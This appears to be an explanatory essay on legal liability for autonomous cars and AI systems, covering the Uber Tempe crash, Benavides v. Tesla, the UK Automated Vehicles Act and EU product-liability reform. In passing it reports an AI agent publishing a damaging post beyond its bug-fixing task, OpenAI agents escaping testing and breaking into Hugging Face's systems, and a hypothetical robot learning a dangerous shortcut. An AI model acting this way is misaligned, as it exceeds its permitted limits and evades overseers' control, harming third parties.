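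Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

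Her lawyers disputed part of this account. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports their claim that she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

### Why prosecutors charged only the operator

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. There, Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her one-page letter gave no reasons. She returned the case against Vasquez and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put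 her on supervised probation for three years. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

One likely explanation is that the case against Vasquez was much simpler. She had a single task and broke a clear rule against using a phone, while Uber's failings were spread across many people and months. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in less than a year. It had no safety division. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

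Uber could hardly have argued that the accident was unforeseeable. It trained its operators with motorised dummies and taught them to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. A reasonable company would have expected its cars to meet people crossing in the wrong place, and that is enough for foreseeability, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of misclassifications that evening.

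### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can absorb blame in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation. A moral crumple zone forms when the public or the courts hold the nearest human responsible for a failure they had only limited control over.

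One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring such systems suddenly had to fly manually. They misunderstood what was happening and stalled the plane. American news coverage focused on their mistakes, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is officially working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the pilot then fails.

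Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and the idea only partly fits this case. The road was lit, Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds, and she could have braked at any moment. But the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had already completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber could not have known that she would look down at that moment, but it could have expected some of its operators to look away from the road, and a second person in the car would have been a fairly cheap precaution.

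So Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one who had to answer for the crash in court. The NTSB questioned Uber and published its findings, but it cannot punish anyone, and federal law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, Uber had to explain itself to a forum that could not impose consequences.

### A Florida jury divides the blame

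A criminal court can only convict or acquit each defendant, whereas a civil jury can split responsibility between them. In the civil case *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver was even more clearly at fault than Vasquez. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

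Earlier plaintiffs had struggled to make Tesla pay. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not argue that they had misused the car. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million and the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, at $200 million. Tesla alone has to pay the punitive damages, so it owes

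0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla does not owe the other $86 million of compensation, which corresponds to McGee's share. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

The plaintiffs said that the car was defective because it lacked three features: one to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, one to check by camera that they were paying attention, and one to brake for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Because all three features concern what the car should do when its driver behaves badly, the jury could find McGee reckless and still blame Tesla for a design that made his recklessness more dangerous.

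Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The victims' side responded in September that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

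Tesla's best argument is about causation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), written with three other business groups, points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. But as in *The T.J. Hooper*, a design isn't necessarily reasonable just because every competitor had the same gap.

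Even if the finding of liability survives, the court could reduce the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it to limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation. That would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total award to about $170 million. The current punitive award is 4.7 times what Tesla owes in compensation but only about 1.6 times the victims' full losses, so the size of any reduction depends heavily on which figure the court uses.

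The case also shows how much victims depend on the manufacturer for evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations.

### Britain's answer

American courts determine responsibility after each crash, while the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle most questions of responsibility before a car reaches the road. The rules protecting the person in the driver's seat were not yet in force when the Act passed in May 2024, and the government later set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full scheme.

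A car must first pass the self-driving test, which requires it to drive safely and legally without a person watching and ready to intervene at once. The government must also publish safety principles that require authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify the feature that does the driving, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which it may operate.

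Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the car drives. SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* says this will be the company that develops the car, or possibly its software supplier. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if the car breaks traffic law or no longer meets the test.

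Some features still need a person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". This person must be in a position to take control but does not have to watch the road. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the car drives, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car. Cars that do not need anyone in the seat must have a licensed operator instead.

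Under the Act, a car can issue a "transition demand", which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes as a notification requiring the user-in-charge to start driving. The demand must give the person a set period that is long enough to prepare, whereas the alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car must also deal safely with a failure to respond, and the user-in-charge loses immunity when the time runs out.

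Victims do not have to wait for anyone to settle these questions. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates people the car injures while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act builds on that arrangement, according to the law firm Shoosmiths.

Suppose a woman is reading a novel in the driver's seat while her authorised car drives itself along a motorway. The car fails to recognise a stationary van and hits it, injuring the van driver, whose claim is worth £400,000. She is the user-in-charge, so the police cannot prosecute her for careless driving. Her insurer pays the van driver, who has to show that the car caused the crash but does not have to find a fault in its software. The insurer then claims the £400,000 from the manufacturer and may have to prove that the car was defective. The insurer is better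 able than the van driver to do this because it has lawyers, engineers and perhaps records of similar crashes. The government can also require the manufacturer to fix the fault or stop the feature from being used.

If the car had signalled her to take over and she had kept reading until the time ran out, she would have lost her immunity and could have been prosecuted as the driver. The van driver would still have been paid, because compulsory motor insurance also covers careless human driving.

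Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had immunity under this system, since Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene at once, and McGee was using Autopilot, which requires supervision. The Act protects people who use cars that can drive themselves, but drivers who supervise weaker systems keep their ordinary liability. It partly compensates by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

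### California's notices for empty cars

If there is nobody in the car, there is no one for a police officer to ticket. In September 2025 an officer in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, make an illegal U-turn and could not issue a ticket, according to AutoSpies. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice instead, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

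A notice carries no fine. Wheelfront, a car news site, says the company must report the details to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the violation is serious. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior".

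The DMV's power to suspend permits matters much more than the fines critics wanted, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company of Waymo's size. The DMV used that power before the notices existed, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. General Motors gave up its robotaxi business in 2024. If officers file them, the notices let the DMV learn about smaller violations before they lead to a similar crash.

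When a car has no safety driver, there is no one in Vasquez's position to blame for a crash. The NTSB is investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica in which a driverless Waymo hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The only parties to the investigation are Waymo and the local police.

### Does responsibility follow autonomy?

A common view is that legal responsibility should move from the user to the manufacturer as cars become more autonomous. For cars without drivers this seems right, mainly because the manufacturer is the one who can prevent the next accident. Punishing a driver changes the behaviour of that driver and perhaps a few others who hear about it, but a software update can change every car in a fleet. After the Tempe crash, Uber rewrote its software to keep its record of a person's movements when it reclassified them. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version,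 the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

The view works less well for cars that share the driving with a human. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Autopilot, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the driver can look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the car needs no human help within defined conditions. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the Arizona State Law Journal, places the Uber car at Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. Yet Uber had given Vasquez a Level 2 job, watching the road with her hands hovering above the wheel.

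Better automation does not necessarily make a car with a supervising driver safer. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, which keeps its driver alert enough to catch 99 out of 100. There will be one crash every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the driver relaxes and catches only nine mistakes out of ten, there will still be one crash every 10,000 miles. The driver is just as liable as before but much less prepared to intervene. Elish notes that Google's self-driving project changed course after concluding that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem".

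Drivers should remain liable at these levels, because otherwise they would have even less reason to watch the road. But manufacturers can do much to keep drivers attentive, such as monitoring them with a camera, and they know from their own data how often drivers stop paying attention. The *Benavides* verdict reflects this shared responsibility, whatever one thinks of the exact percentages. Responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the harm and how easily, and the degree of autonomy is only a rough guide to that.

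The business groups supporting Tesla object that large verdicts act as an "innovation tax", but this objection is weak when the money compensates victims. Suppose crashes cost owners of human-driven cars $1,000 a year each through their insurance, and a self-driving car halves that cost. A manufacturer that had to pay for every crash could add $500 a year to the price, and its customers would still save $500. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products.

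Punitive damages are harder to defend in this way because they come on top of the loss. Economists sometimes justify them by arguing that wrongdoers often escape paying. By this reasoning, a $243 million award for a $43 million share of the harm would be about right if companies like Tesla paid in only one such case out of six. Many similar cases against Tesla ended in settlement or dismissal before trial, and the settlement terms are often secret, so it's hard to know how often the company has paid.

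### AI agents have no road

The British scheme depends on knowing where a car will drive and what it should do there. An authorisation can be limited to motorways, and inspectors can compare the car with a competent driver who follows a detailed traffic code. A general AI agent has no such limits. The Rathbun agent, for example, was meant to fix software bugs but could also publish blog posts. No regulator could have tested everything it might do, and there is no accepted standard for a careful and competent agent. Elish raised this problem for machine learning in general when she asked how anyone could certify "an unbounded system".

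Limits make it possible to say in advance who is responsible for what. A company could, for example, obtain authorisation for an agent that pays invoices of up to $1,000 to approved suppliers. The company, not the customer, would then be liable for wrong payments. The limit would have to hold in practice, though. A car cannot leave the road network without someone noticing, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment. Limits alone also do not make a system predictable. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, yet the software still could not recognise a jaywalker.

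Number plates and compulsory insurance would be easier to copy for AI agents, because neither requires a defined task. Someone hit by a car can usually trace its owner and claim from an insurer, while Shambaugh could do neither. Insurers would find agents harder to price than cars, though, because they have nothing like a century of crash records for them.

In one respect, handing control to a human should be easier with an AI agent than with a self-driving car. A car approaching a stationary van has a few seconds at most, but an agent about to publish a post can usually wait until someone has read it. The law could require agents to wait for human review before taking actions that are hard to undo.

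## Europe's liability rules for unexpected machine behaviour

Britain could settle responsibility for self-driving cars in advance because it was dealing with one kind of machine. The European Union has sought rules for every kind, from kitchen robots to trading software, and has tried four approaches in ten years. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day pay for the damage they cause. In 2020 it asked for a law making the operators of dangerous AI systems pay for damage, however careful they had been. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed making it easier for victims to prove that somebody had been careless, but it later withdrew the plan. Only the fourth approach, a revision of the EU's 1985 law on defective products, survived. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

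### Electronic persons

In its resolution of 16 February 2017 on robotics, the Parliament asked the Commission to study several ways of compensating victims, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More controversially, it suggested that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might in the long run become "electronic persons" and make good any damage they caused. This would have been a form of legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans have this status, and so do companies, which can own property and go to court even though nobody believes they think or feel.

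The argument for electronic personhood started from the responsibility gap. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it becomes to regard it as a mere tool of its maker or owner. If the robot were an electronic person, the victim would have an identifiable defendant with a fund to pay compensation, and nobody would have to work out which human was at fault.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also found no legal model that fitted. A robot with the status of a human would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or wages. A robot with the status of a company would still need people to direct it, and those people could answer for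 the harm themselves. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, accused manufacturers of trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines.

A Commission expert group also rejected electronic persons in November 2019, for a more practical reason. The group found that existing people and companies could answer for the harm, and that an electronic person would help victims only if it had money. Giving it a fixed sum would in effect cap liability. If a manufacturer endows each of its delivery robots with €50,000 and one of them does €500,000 of damage, the victim recovers a tenth of the loss. The manufacturer then has a reason to spend on safety only as if the worst accident cost €50,000. This is the judgment-proof problem again, but here the manufacturer chooses how much money the defendant has.

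### Agents without owners

AI agents have revived the idea. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. If the agent was also built from open-source code by hundreds of contributors, the victim may find no human to sue.

Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can separate. An agent could have the duty to pay damages without a right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it is conscious. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment, because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

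Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, think that even maritime law does not treat a ship as a person. They note that in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the form of the lawsuit only gave the court power over property whose owners were absent or unknown, and the court did not hold the casks responsible for anything. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard expect more human-like systems to seriously strain the distinction between persons and objects, but think that today's liability cases may be manageable without treating AI systems as persons.

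A ship under arrest also cannot trade elsewhere, whereas a seized AI agent may have copies running in other places, and its money may be gone before a judge hears of the case. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes a condition set by the legal scholars Hadfield and Koh that an agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Someone would therefore have to register and fund the agent before it does any harm.

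Brensing's own proposal uses company law to do this. The AI system would act through an operating company with a narrow purpose, which could own assets, sign contracts and appear in court. A holding company under human control would sit above it, bear ultimate liability and have the power to dissolve the arrangement. Brensing also reports the main objection, raised by the law professor Lynn LoPucki in 2017, that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and conceal illegal business.

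The holding company meets LoPucki's objection only if the humans who control it actually pay. But then the victim's money comes from those humans, and an ordinary company with a duty to insure would protect the victim just as well. Legal personhood would add most when no responsible human can be found, but people who release agents anonymously are the least likely to register a company for them. The operator of the Rathbun agent, for example, would have been very unlikely to register one.

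### Strict liability with a ceiling

The 2019 expert group had preferred that whoever controls and benefits from a dangerous machine should pay for the harm it causes. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law along these lines, in a resolution drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss. The Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the later proposal, describes this as a request for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems.

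The draft law attached to the resolution distinguished two operators. The "frontend" operator decides to use the system and benefits from it, such as a hospital that uses a surgical robot. The "backend" operator keeps defining the system's features and supplying data and support, as a software company might. If a high-risk system caused harm, neither could avoid liability by showing that it had been careful or that the harm came from an autonomous process in the machine. Only force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have resisted, would excuse them. For other AI systems, the operator would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault.

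The European Parliament's proposal would close the responsibility gap by law for high-risk systems, because a victim's claim would no longer depend on what anyone could have predicted. In return, it would cap operators' liability at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property. It would also require operators to carry insurance. The cap supports this requirement, since an insurer can price a new risk more easily if it knows the most it could have to pay.

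The €2 million ceiling would have left some victims without full compensation. If a driverless shuttle injured 20 people who each lost €300,000, their claims would total €6 million. The operator or its insurer would pay €2 million, so each victim would receive €100,000 and bear the other €200,000, despite having had no say in whether the shuttle ran.

Whether the operator is the right person to pay is also debatable. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study for its legal committee, argued for strict liability of the party best able to control and manage the risk. A hospital that operates a surgical robot can stop using it but cannot rewrite its software. Bertolini's later study for the same committee, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible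 operator so that victims would know whom to sue.

### The proposal that governments did not want

The Commission chose a milder course in September 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have left fault as the basis of liability and made fault easier to connect with harm. Take a man whom a bank's AI system turns down for a loan. Even if he can show that the bank skipped a legally required test for bias, he also has to show that the omission led to his own rejection, which may mean explaining one calculation inside an opaque model. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed that link if he showed three things:

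1. The bank had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.
3. The output caused his loss.

The bank could then have tried to rebut the presumption. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

This would have helped victims whose difficulty was that the AI system was opaque, but it would have done little about unpredictability, because victims would still have had to show that a human had been careless. If an AI system caused harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, the victim would have received no compensation.

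Even so, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reports that the Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 in May to reject the text. The Commission completed the withdrawal in October. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that a commissioner, Jozef Síkela, later blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments vote on EU laws.

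### What the revised product law changes

The 1985 Product Liability Directive made manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The directive favoured the makers of machines that learn because lawyers could argue about whether a downloaded program was a product, and because a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale.

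The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs on a distant server, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong, because a warning does not make an unsafe product safe.

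Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can send updates, and during that time it remains liable for defects that the product's software develops. These include defects caused by faulty updates, by machine-learning algorithms or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. This rule largely removes Scherer's worry about superseding causes, because the designer of a learning machine stays responsible for what the machine learns, at least while the designer can still update it.

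Recital 32 holds whoever designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" liable when that behaviour does harm. This is close to Abungu's argument about abstraction choices. But recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, guide judges in reading the articles that follow and do not create duties by themselves.

### A robot that learned to hurry

Suppose a freelance translator in Cologne buys a household robot in March 2027 for €8,000. The manufacturer is outside the EU and sells through an importer in Rotterdam. In September the manufacturer sends an update that lets the robot learn quicker routes through the home. The robot learns to take corners without slowing down, because this finishes its chores sooner. In November it comes out of the kitchen at full speed, knocks her over and breaks her hip.

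She can sue the manufacturer and, because it is outside the EU, also the importer. If a defective AI model from another company made the robot unsafe, she can sue that company too. Each of them is liable for the whole sum, and they can argue among themselves about who pays in the end. So she does not have to work out which company in the supply chain had the relevant knowledge and control.

To get evidence from the manufacturer, she must next present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a hospital report and a neighbour's account of the robot's driving. The court can then order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, which could include movement logs, its tests of the update and complaints from other customers. The manufacturer may also have to compile this evidence into a form she can follow. If it fails to comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The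 plaintiffs in *Benavides* had no such presumption when Tesla's crash data went missing.

Germany has gone further than the directive requires. Its courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and safety authorities that are not party to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But courts will not presume that a product is defective because one of these third parties refuses.

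| Issue | What she has to show | How the court can help her |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Nothing | Not needed |
| Damage | Her injury and losses | No presumption |
| Defect | That the robot was unsafe | Presumes it after an obvious malfunction, a breach of safety rules or a refusal to disclose |
| Causation | That the defect caused her fall | Presumes it if the injury is typical of the defect |
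| Defect or causation, in a very complex case | That it is likely | Presumes the rest |

The manufacturer will probably deny an obvious malfunction, saying that the robot moved within the speeds given in the manual and that the claimant stepped into its path. She can then rely on the rule for complex cases. She has to argue that the technology makes proof excessively difficult, but she does not have to explain how the robot learns or why its learning is hard to trace. If the logs record two collisions with furniture in the 26 weeks before the update and 12 in the eight weeks after it, the rate has risen about twentyfold, from 0.08 a week to 1.5, which should be enough to make a defect likely.

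The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the injured person had covered the robot's sensors. The court can also reduce the injured person's compensation if their negligence contributed to the accident.

If she wins, she recovers €40,000 for treatment and care, €6,000 in lost earnings and €1,500 for a laptop that the robot crushed. She used the laptop partly for work, but the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. Germany also allows damages for pain and suffering. She cannot recover the €3,000 it costs to recreate her translation files, because the directive does not cover data used for work. She also cannot recover the price of the robot if the collision wrecked it, though she may have a contract claim against the seller.

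### When nobody could have known

Under the development risk defence, the manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the manufacturer cannot plead its own ignorance. The defence could succeed if the manufacturer showed that the robot's habit came from an unusual combination of a narrow corner, a thick rug and the translator's daily routine, and that no known test would have revealed it.

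The outcome then depends on what counts as the defect. As in disputes about foreseeability, the manufacturer will prefer the narrower description, that the defect is the particular habit this robot acquired in this flat, which nobody could have discovered. But the defect could instead be the robot's capacity to acquire dangerous habits, and engineers have known for years that machines that learn by trial and error find unwanted shortcuts.

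Courts reached opposite conclusions under the 1985 directive in cases about infected blood. In 1999 an Amsterdam court considered the case of a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. Blood banks knew that infected donations could slip through, but no test could have detected the virus in that donation. The court found the blood defective but accepted the development-risks defence. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which concerned hepatitis C, the English High Court rejected that defence. The judge held that producers who know some bags carry the virus are liable even if they don't know which ones.

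The English view fits learning machines better. A manufacturer that sells 100,000 robots cannot predict which one will learn something dangerous, but it can test a few hundred in varied homes, limit the robots' speed, buy insurance and set its price accordingly. The translator can do none of this. Recital 32 supports the same result, though not conclusively, because it concerns whether a product is defective, while the defence applies to products that are defective. A judge could hold that the robot was defective because it developed unexpected behaviour, and then excuse the manufacturer because nobody could have discovered the defect.

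The defence may also depend on the date at which knowledge is assessed. The article refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer will prefer the earlier date, when people knew less. The corresponding recital mentions only the period of control, which would last until the accident for a robot that still receives updates. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide which date applies.

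Member states may also exclude the defence, within limits. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. Under that draft, if the same robot knocked someone down in Helsinki, the manufacturer would have to pay even if the danger had been undiscoverable, whereas in Stockholm it might not have to. The defence matters most for the least understood machines, and when it succeeds, the victim bears the loss from the unknown risk.

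### Harms outside the directive

The kind of harm will be a more common obstacle to claims. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim under it, although they may under other laws. The directive covers an injury caused by a defective AI system steering a car but not, as Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* explains, bad career advice from a language model.

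The directive leaves out much of the harm AI agents can do, because most of them act through accounts and messages. An agent that empties its user's bank account, for example, causes a financial loss but no injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable, even without fault, for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. Scott Shambaugh would also have had no claim under it, because the harm the Rathbun agent did was to his reputation. The directive also exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

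Companies cannot claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The agents were also still in testing, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has not put on the market or into service. In September, four members of the European Parliament, including Voss, asked for a new AI Liability Act to close such gaps, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*.

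The Parliament debated the question on 22 October. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who wants a law that also covers testing and development (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her comparison is slightly off target, because the revised directive covers the charger's nearest equivalent, a robot that injures someone at home. The gap concerns harms that chargers do not cause, such as a lost job offer or a hacked company.

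Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, already provides a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators fine companies, but the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei has pointed out that fines go to the authorities, not to the victim. An argument by Kai Zenner, who advises Voss, might appeal more to Kokalari's side. In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, he argues that clear liability encourages companies to adopt AI because it lets them put a price on a risk they could otherwise hardly insure.

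Italy has introduced its own liability rules without waiting for EU-wide ones. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there can ask for disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The first two measures are similar to what the Commission had proposed for the whole Union. If other countries also adopt their own rules, companies will face the differing national laws that a single directive was meant to prevent.

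### Twenty-seven national laws

Each of the 27 EU member states must pass a law implementing the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

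The delay matters because an injured person normally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company. Judges in a country that has missed the deadline for implementing it must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a disclosure procedure that their legislature has not enacted. The victim might have a claim against the state for its delay, but pursuing it would require a second, slow lawsuit.

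The 1985 directive continues to govern products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, so the old and new regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Two neighbours could own identical robots, bought a month apart, and have different rights when the same update makes both dangerous. However, a substantial modification, including one that results from an AI system's continuous learning, makes a machine count as a new product from that moment. The owner of the older robot could therefore argue that the update was such a modification and brought the robot under the new rules.

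### Paying when nobody is liable

The revised directive does not require anyone to carry insurance, so a victim can win in court and then find that the manufacturer is bankrupt. The victim can also lose the case because of the development risk defence. In both situations, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims of defective products from a fund, preferably one that uses no public money.

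Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi had proposed a broader fund in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020). They argued that when nobody could have foreseen a harm, ordinary liability law offers no good solution, and companies cannot calculate what a court might make them pay. They suggested guarantee schemes modelled on those that repay savers when a bank fails, funded at least partly by the AI industry. The schemes would pay claims that victims would find hard or impossible to enforce in court.

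| Fund | When it pays | Who finances it |
|---|---|---|
| National fund under the directive | A product was defective, but nobody is liable or able to pay | Preferably not taxpayers |
| The Erdélyis' guarantee scheme | Litigation would be extremely hard or impossible | At least partly the AI industry |
| Guarantee bodies for road accidents | The driver is uninsured or nobody can trace them | Usually motor insurers |

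The Erdélyis' scheme could cover the most cases. A person harmed by an agent with no owner could claim compensation from the scheme without a court first having to declare the agent a person. Victims would be paid without a search for the human at fault, which is what the European Parliament wanted from electronic personhood in 2017. The scheme would also pool the money, so compensation would not depend on how much a single robot owns.

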